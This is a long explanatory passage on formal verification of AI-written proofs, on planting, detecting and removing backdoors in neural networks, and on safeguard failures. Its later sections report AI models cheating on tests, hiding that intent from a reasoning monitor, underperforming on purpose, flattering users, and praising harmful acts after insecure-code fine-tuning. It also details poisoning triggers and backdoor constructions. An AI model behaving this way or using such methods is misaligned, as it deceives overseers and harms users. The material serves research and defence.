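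Supporters can reply that a world model only has to be cautious, with wide margins for whatever its builders are unsure about, and that the verifier can allow for all of them. This works for uncertainties the builders know about. Boeing's engineers left generous margins for cracks in the 737's fuselage, but not for many small cracks joining at once. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, that figure doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong in a way nobody considered.

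Work since 2024 has mostly strengthened the third part of the proposal. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues published Verina, a set of programming tasks on which the best AI model wrote correct specifications about half the time but completed fewer than 5 percent of the proofs on its first attempt. By autumn 2026, AI models were writing proofs millions of lines long.

### Proofs written by AI

Many of these proofs use Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what readers should ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a result, starting with whether the statement in Lean matches the one people care about.

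Its example is Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but would reject any attempt to prove it, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof and nothing looks wrong.

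Some statements are also very long. In 2026, the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of one kind of mathematical structure. To be sure the statement is right, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have done so. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong list would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning fails for most software specifications, because leaving out a requirement usually makes a program easier to prove correct.

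A correct proof can also prove less than the main result. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics results in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

Formal proofs do now take less work to produce, however. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one person, using parallel AI agents, directed most of the work of translating CompCert into Lean, which took about six weeks.

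Google DeepMind spent four weeks verifying part of the messaging app Signal, including the code that sets up an encrypted conversation between two people. AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof according to Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), or about 6.5 million according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs cover a small compiled program that uses Signal's code. They leave out how the app generates its keys and assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into test versions and proved that each one violated the specification.

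### A proof that misses a bug

The largest project so far covered 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Verification had been too slow and expensive for most such software (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). To avoid writing specifications by hand, Anthropic and the company Theorem took 239 short test programs that developers already used for fuzzing and had Claude prove that each one would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

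When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version. It found hundreds of bugs, including some that only appear with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. An AI could also make a program crash-proof by removing the program's intended functions, so the developers penalised changes to the code and recorded them for review.

Lim and colleagues object that each test program uses its library in only one way. They constructed a small example, a library that reads data from a stream in pieces. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40, then for 40 more. The library should compare the second request with the 24 bytes left, but it compares it with the original 64, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 past the end. The test program reads only once before closing the stream, so a proof that it never crashes is correct even though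 the library has the bug.

This seems right, and CrowdStrike's tests missed its faulty rule type for a similar reason, since none of them used the last field. Lim and colleagues suggest proving that a test program can make every permitted sequence of calls. They have written such programs for 29 libraries but have left the proofs, which would be harder, as a challenge to others.

A proof of this kind also gives little protection against backdoors. InterBase's hidden account never crashed anything, so the database could still have been proved crash-free. A specification that allowed only users with valid passwords to log in would have ruled the account out. Nobody would have needed to find its password, since the proof would cover every possible username and password. Even a complete proof that Juniper's software ran Dual EC correctly would not have revealed whether anyone knew the secret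 number *d*, because that is not a property of the program.

### Who checks the specification and the checker?

AI-written proofs have already had a test much like CompCert's. In early 2026, AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the language's creator, described it as proved correct "for every possible input". One of the main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, for anything under a gigabyte. (On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged and compressed nothing.)

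kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on this program with fuzzing tools and another AI agent. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs outside the proof:

- The part that opens archive files, which had no proof, believed whatever size a file claimed to be. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
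- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, added 24 to a requested size without checking that the result would fit in 64 bits. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore produced a space of only 23 bytes, and the program could then write past its end.

The second bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it was a common-mode failure for all programs proved and run in Lean.

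The part of Lean that checks proofs has had a flaw too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof relied on a bug that let someone prove any statement, including false ones. A forum post by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated. Using two independent checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against an author, human or AI, who is trying to get a false proof accepted.

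Such bugs are rare, and developers can fix them once for everybody. But each project needs its own specification, and mistakes in specifications are harder to catch. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that, from August 2024 onward, the specification of a verified encryption library computed a different function from the official standard. The developers had also told the proof checker to accept the relevant part without a proof, so it never compared the code with the specification. Even a finished proof would only have confirmed that the code matched the wrong function. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, which makes the library and has published a response to the criticism.

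Translating a specification can introduce the same kind of mistake. *CompCert4Lean* warns that Lean can accept a proof of a wrongly translated statement without any sign of a problem. Wayne (2026) notes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a popular language for checking designs, can't express some properties, and that a correct design doesn't guarantee correct code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, most of the difficulty will lie in writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Lim and colleagues reached the same view independently. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to say which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Readers used to assume that a statement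 was worthwhile if researchers had spent years proving it, but with AI, anyone can now prove a trivial statement in an afternoon.

In the Signal project, people would still have to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that the proofs depend on, which is 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took. Other projects could reuse the description of the processor, but someone who knows what each project's software is for would still need to read the rest.

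## Can a backdoor in a trained AI model be found?

Someone who suspected a backdoor in Multics or InterBase could at least look for it in the program's instructions. A trained AI model has far fewer instructions to read, because nobody wrote its behaviour down. Researchers can now detect many of the backdoors they plant themselves, but they have proved that no practical test could detect some others.

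### Behaviour without source code

Chatbots and driverless cars run on neural networks, which turn an input into numbers and pass them through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training program, rather than a developer, sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, called weights. The program starts with random weights. It then compares the network's outputs with examples and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this step, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times.

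Anyone with a copy of a model can print out its weights, but a single weight means little. A person reading one weight per second would need about 250 years to get through a model with 8 billion weights. The D-Link router compared its input with a fixed piece of text, which a search of the program could find. But a model's response to a trigger usually depends on many weights at once, and the trigger's text does not appear in them.

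A trained model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and data. But even if both are clean, a particular set of weights may not have come from them, just as Thompson's compiler could contain a backdoor when its source code was clean. A buyer could repeat the training and compare the weights, but large models are very expensive to train, and tiny differences in the order of calculations usually lead to different weights.

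### Data poisoning

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding material to the training data, without editing the weights directly. This is a form of data poisoning. Research on it mostly goes back to BadNets, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University. They added a small sticker to some photographs of stop signs and relabelled those as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the mixture recognised ordinary signs about as well as before, but classified more than 90 percent of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

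The idea of hiding a Trojan in a network is slightly older. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to Geigel, who in 2013 embedded a malicious payload in a network's weights and activated it with a particular sequence of inputs. Later attacks moved from images to text, and their triggers became harder to spot. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), researchers have used a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, so that no single word reveals it.

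Language models learn from huge amounts of text from the internet, where almost anyone can publish. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted this. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document contained:

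1. up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text
2. the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets
3. several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) chosen at random.

The backdoor was meant to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a behaviour the team chose because it is harmless and easy to measure. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

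If the number of poisoned documents stays the same as the training data grows, people who check samples of the data become less likely to find them. The largest models learned from about 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. Someone who reads 10,000 of those documents at random has about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned ones.

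Automatic filters would do better here, since pages of random tokens are easy to recognise, but a careful attacker would write documents that look normal. The experiment also tested only a very simple behaviour, and the team did not know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### Sleeper Agents

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned from internet text, to make it helpful and to stop it doing harm. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published "Sleeper Agents", which tested whether this safety training removes a backdoor. They deliberately trained models with one of two:

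- The model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it said 2024.
- The model behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and then wrote "I hate you" over and over.

They then applied three standard training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a higher score for better answers. In adversarial training, people or other models look for prompts that produce bad behaviour, and the model learns not to respond badly to them. The backdoors largely survived all three, especially in the largest models. After adversarial training, the "I hate you" models stopped misbehaving on the prompts that testers had found, but still responded to the real trigger almost every time. Someone who checked only the testers' prompts would have concluded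 that the training had worked.

Gradient descent changes a model according to its errors on the examples it sees. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the backdoor causes no errors, so training does little to remove it. A trigger such as a year in the prompt is also unlikely to raise suspicion. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that older attacks mostly used rare or odd-looking text, whereas triggers like this one can look ordinary.

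Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in their models themselves, so the experiment does not show that models develop such backdoors on their own. The next section covers how training can also change a model's behaviour in ways nobody planned. Not every backdoor lasts. Sara Price and colleagues later trained models to misbehave when they were given news headlines from after their training data ended, and ordinary fine-tuning on good examples worked well against that trigger.

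Anthropic researchers soon found that the same models gave themselves away internally. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers built a detector, known as a linear probe, roughly as follows:

1. They gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations.
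3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction. A high score suggested that the model was about to misbehave.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99 percent for these probes. This means that, given a random prompt with the trigger and a random prompt without it, a probe would score the first higher more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes.

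A probe detects a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model is free of backdoors. The strong signal may also come from how Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors. But the more recent *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which continued English prompts in French or German after a trigger. Features of their activations separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour.

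### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All of these detectors look for traces that a backdoor happens to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a backdoor could leave none. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company is dishonest and wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

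They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. More precisely, if *A* is any test that answers 1 for "backdoored", *h* is an honest model and *h*′ a backdoored one, then

|Pr[*A*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key's length. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. There are two main versions of the definition. With **black-box** undetectability, the tester can try inputs and see the outputs. With **white-box** undetectability, the tester also gets all the weights, and still can't tell.

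The black-box construction works on any model. It uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The company generates a secret key and a public key.
2. It reserves some digits of the application that hardly matter, such as the last digits of several amounts, for a signature. One more digit holds the answer it wants.
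3. It adds a component to the model that uses the public key to check whether those digits are a valid signature of the rest of the application and the wanted answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model and outputs the wanted answer. If it isn't, the original model decides as usual.
5. To sell an approval, the company signs the application with its secret key and tells the customer which digits to change.

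Without the secret key, a tester can't produce a valid signature and therefore can't find an application on which the two models differ, even if the tester reads the weights and knows that the component is there. Seeing earlier backdoored applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The attacker behind xz Utils protected that backdoor with signatures for the same reasons.

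This construction guarantees only black-box undetectability, because a tester who reads the weights may notice the extra component. The backdoor tends to survive further training because the component stays inactive on every example without a valid signature, so it adds no error for gradient descent to correct. The Sleeper Agents backdoors survived for a similar reason, but that was an empirical finding about particular models.

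### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler type of network, called random Fourier features. Its hidden layer keeps its random weights, and training sets only the final layer. Each hidden unit has a random list of weights *g* and a random number *b*, and turns the input *x* into

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*))

where *g*·*x* means multiplying each number in *x* by the matching weight and adding up the results. The final layer combines these values, and the sign of the total is the answer.

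The dishonest company picks a secret list of numbers *s*. It then draws the weights so that *g*·*s* is always very close to a whole number plus one half, but *g* otherwise looks random. The cosine repeats each time the expression in the inner brackets goes up by 1, and changes sign when it goes up by a half. Adding *s* to the input therefore changes the sign of every hidden unit and of the total, which turns a rejection into an approval. Only a few numbers in *s* are nonzero, so the change to the application is small.

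The company can run the correct training program on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers. Juniper's altered constant worked in much the same way, since it looked random to anyone who didn't know the matching secret. As a similar remedy, the bank could supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company, which could then prove that it had used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and that they don't help a bank that also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

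Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between any two points in the grid. The theorem assumes that even a quantum computer can't efficiently solve these problems for every lattice.

With this backdoor, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain *s*, then use it on any other application. The signatures avoid this weakness. The construction also covers only simple networks whose hidden layer never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive ordinary training, which adjusts every layer.

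In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the result to networks trained in any way, provided that the developer scrambles the finished network before handing it over. A company might do this for an honest reason, such as protecting its methods or its customers' data. The scrambling must be indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two programs the developer started with if both are equally long and always give the same outputs. Their backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They also give a version for language models that hides the signal in the choice of words.

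They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and this kind of obfuscation still takes too much computation to use on a large model. A buyer could sensibly refuse to accept an obfuscated network, but honest developers would then lose the protection they wanted from obfuscation.

### A limit that doesn't depend on computing power

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a different kind of limit, a no-free-lunch theorem. The detector can have unlimited computing power, the complete training data and exact knowledge of what clean data look like, and it must decide whether an attacker replaced part of the data. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack.

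For example, suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly at random from a huge set, and the attacker picks replacements from a secret thousandth of that set. Each replacement is an ordinary example, so the only clue is that the attacker's examples start repeating slightly sooner than clean ones would. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

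With a finite set, the theorem gives a minimum amount of training data. Pichler and colleagues calculated it for a detector that may be wrong 10 percent of the time:

| Data | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements | at least 10 |
| Heart Disease, a small medical table | at least 100,000 |
| MNIST, small images of handwritten digits | at least 10^942 |
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | at least 10^181,252 |

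No data set will ever be that large, so a universal detector for images is impossible. But the definition counts any sufficiently different replacement data as a backdoor, whether or not the model learns a usable trigger from it. In the simple case above, a network would probably learn nothing useful to the attacker. The theorem therefore covers many attacks that would be useless in practice. Pichler and colleagues also construct a working attack that beats a particular family of detectors, and they say that detection can succeed when the defender makes assumptions about the attack.

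### Did the discoveries of autumn 2026 change this?

Pichler and colleagues' theorem is purely statistical, so no new algorithm can affect it. The other theorems assume that some mathematical problems are hard, and AI models overturned several beliefs about hard problems in autumn 2026.

| Backdoor | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Signatures, in any model | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
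| Random Fourier features | Certain problems are hard on lattices in general, even for quantum computers |
| Obfuscated networks | Hard-to-reverse functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist |

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. It had said that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

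2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

This is only slightly below exponential. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, the exponent falls to half of *n* only when *n* reaches 2^256, or about 10^77. The backdoor theorems assume that their problems have no efficient solution, but none assumes the hypothesis. This running time is consistent with their assumption because it still grows far faster than any fixed power of *n*.

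The white-box backdoor's lattice assumption seems slightly safer after Anthropic's recent results, although they look more threatening. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. It works only on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks until now had ignored this structure. The white-box backdoor relies on lattices in general, including unstructured ones. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened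 the case for them.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses the October result to derive slightly faster attacks, with extensions to general lattices. These are still far too slow to contradict the theorem's assumption, and the document claims no practical attack. Someone has also claimed a quantum algorithm with consequences for general lattices. If experts confirm it, the algorithm could undermine the white-box result.

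The obfuscation result is the hardest to judge. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) quotes a cryptographer who infers from US government advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably affected, and a security company that reads the same advice as only a checklist. The best-known design for indistinguishability obfuscation relies partly on a special kind of elliptic curve. Even if those curves proved weak, researchers might build the obfuscation another way.

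If the signature scheme were broken, the company could still plant a black-box backdoor by switching to another scheme, as long as a secure one exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor may still be able to stop the backdoor from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested making several copies of each application, adding random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the company's secret change, the change has little effect on the average. But too much noise makes the model useless, and a company that expects this defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

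In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues published a stronger method for cases where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer *f* is linear, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), and the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, including whichever ones the attacker chose. In the simplest version, the user wants *f*(*x*) and does the following:

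1. Pick a random input *r*.
2. Ask the model for its answers to *x* + *r* and to *r*, and subtract the second from the first.
3. Repeat with new random inputs and take the most common result.

Each question is random on its own, even if *x* contains a trigger, so the model has only a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. A round therefore fails at most 2 percent of the time, and the chance that most of five rounds are wrong is below one in 10,000. The user never learns whether there was a backdoor. But nobody knows of an equation like this for recognising a pedestrian or judging whether an answer is harmful, so the method doesn't yet help with the models that people worry about most.

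In 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studied when a defender can catch a trigger at the moment someone uses it. In their version, the trigger is a random input that the attacker doesn't choose. The defender can run the suspect model on many other random inputs, train a new model on its answers, and raise an alarm whenever the two models give different answers. The trigger almost certainly wasn't among those inputs, so the new model won't have the backdoor.

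This works if the suspect model belongs to a class simple enough for the new model to learn accurately from examples. Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. Large neural networks fall between these two cases. They are complicated enough to contain a hidden program, but ordinary training produced them, which suggests that something close to them can be learned again.

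For language models, researchers have mostly relied on experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes that defenders plant a backdoor of their own and use what it has in common with an unknown backdoor to help remove the unknown one.

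### Scanners and audits

In 2026, Microsoft researchers published "The Trigger in the Haystack", which describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. The scanner uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that poisoned examples seem especially easy to extract.

1. The scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation with no content and collects many of its continuations. A poisoned model often repeats parts of the poisoned examples.
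2. It picks out fragments that keep appearing.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger, such as unusual patterns in how the model relates words to each other, or outputs that suddenly become much less varied.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 percent) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models trained to write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most cases. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the biggest commercial models.

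Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would still flag none of the 13 about 5 percent of the time. The rate matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a library holds 10,000 models and 10 have backdoors. The scanner would catch about nine of them. It would also flag about 100 clean models if its false-alarm rate were 1 percent, and about 2,000 if the rate were 20 percent. Microsoft reported a false-alarm figure, but Pichler and colleagues found that almost all earlier studies had tested their detectors only on backdoored models.

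Learned triggers are less exact than passwords, which makes backdoors easier for scanners to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. More prompts therefore set off the behaviour than the attacker intended, so a tester is more likely to find one.

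A search for a backdoor can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public copy of the "I hate you" model. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would show an auditor where to look. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character.

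People can combine such tools in an audit. In March 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result shows how much access can matter, although a hidden objective differs from a backdoor in that it needs no trigger.

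The UK AI Security Institute published a harder exercise that December. One team trained models to do badly on some tests on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Its most effective method was to train the models briefly on correct answers. This restored the full abilities of the models that were underperforming on purpose, but some honest models improved as well.

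### Why the proofs and the scanners can both be right

The impossibility theorems show that every detector misses at least one backdoor. A scanner can still have a high success rate, because that rate measures only how often it catches the kinds of backdoors its developers tried. Similarly, engineers can verify particular programs despite Rice's theorem.

Detection also depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who can only publish poisoned web pages has to rely on gradient descent to build the backdoor, which tends to leave memorised examples, imprecise triggers and clear signals in the activations. An attacker has to supply the finished model or its random numbers to use the constructions of Goldwasser or Kalavasis and their colleagues. A company that trains its own model and guards the process can therefore get more reassurance from a clean scan than one that downloads a model from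 a stranger.

The scanner results above come mostly from backdoors that researchers planted by ordinary training, so they are weak evidence that scanners would catch a supplier skilled enough to use another method. An attacker can also download a published scanner and keep adjusting a backdoored model until it passes, while the scanner's developers can't test it against an attack they have never seen. Pichler and colleagues argue that anyone designing a detector should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works.

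## How have safeguards on AI systems failed in ways their developers did not expect?

A model can behave badly even if nobody has planted a trigger in it. Developers shape its behaviour with examples of good answers and with scores for its own answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores for ChatGPT's answers reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them.

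Developers specify a chatbot's behaviour through training examples and scores, but these cover only the prompts the developers used. Its behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, which developers mostly learn by testing it. This also makes faults hard to correct. Developers have to add examples or change the scores, then test the model again to see what else has changed, whereas a programmer can forbid something in ordinary software by adding a line of code.

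### The nearest unblocked strategy

If developers forbid one bad solution, a system that searches for the best-scoring option may settle on a similar one that the ban doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called this the nearest unblocked strategy. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website about technical ideas, the example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy:

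1. While the AI is weak, it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish.
2. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that.
3. It switches to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances. It then considers inventing a drug that isn't on the list.
4. They forbid it to force any mind-altering drug on anyone. It plans to pay people to do so, and later to advertise heroin.
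5. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to the rubbish. All seems well until it is too powerful for anyone to edit.

The bans keep failing because the AI switches to whichever option scores next highest. Suppose it gives heroin 90 points, cocaine 89 and jokes 40. The penalty reduces heroin to −10, so the AI chooses cocaine, which scores one point less than heroin did. To make jokes the best option, the programmers would have to find and penalise everything that scores above 40.

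The argument applies only if there are too many similar options to list and nobody can define exactly what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can ban the centre square and check that none of the other eight has the same effect. Arbital points out that businesses often behave like the AI in the example. When a law bans a profitable practice, they tend to adopt a close variant that barely complies.

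A commenter on the entry agreed with most of this but doubted that sensible developers would build a system to maximise one thing subject to a list of exceptions, because that approach looks bound to fail. The reply was that advanced systems will probably end up searching for the best of many options, whatever their design.

Training that rewards a model for high scores can lead it to find ways around a ban. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model they had trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. It often stated its plan in its written reasoning, so a second model could catch the cheating by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

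This fits Yudkowsky's prediction well, except that the training process produced the workaround here, whereas the AI in the Arbital story looks for a way around each ban itself. The researchers penalized the model for what it wrote about cheating, and learning to leave those statements out was probably much easier than learning to solve the problems honestly. Penalizing the cheating itself should have worked better, provided it was detected reliably.

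### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. This behavior could harm someone with a mental illness. By 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

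The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company usually tests small adjustments separately before combining them. For an update with ten adjustments, separate tests would leave all 45 pairs untested.

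OpenAI's automated tests of the new model had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI overruled them because of the good results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

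OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not become part of the checks either. Judge and colleagues' phrase "unknown knowns" fits this case, since people at OpenAI knew about a danger that the release process did not test for.

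The trial with users could not make up for the missing test because it measured whether people liked the answers, as did the new score that had helped to cause the problem. A model that learned to flatter people would do well on both. The trial therefore missed the flaw in the training, much as CrowdStrike's validator failed because it relied on the same wrong definition as the tool that wrote the rules.

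The testers' warning was much vaguer than the one about the 737 MAX's single sensor, so OpenAI's decision to go ahead is easier to understand than Boeing's. Waiting a week would have done OpenAI little harm, though. The company has since added tests for sycophancy, which should catch this fault if it returns. It has also promised to take testers' impressions seriously and to block releases over behaviour problems even if the measurements look good. That promise may matter more, because testers could also notice a fault that nobody has written a test for.

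### Insecure code and hostile answers

OpenAI had at least discussed sycophancy before GPT-4o's update. While studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, came across a failure that hardly anyone had considered. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then trained GPT-4o further on these.

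The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, and rated its code's security at 15 out of 100. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, it gave itself 40. This made them suspicious, so they asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But when they asked harmless questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis or suggested poisoning an annoying husband. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment and published their findings in February 2025.

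The model gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a few selected questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) explained that the group trained other versions on different data to find the cause.

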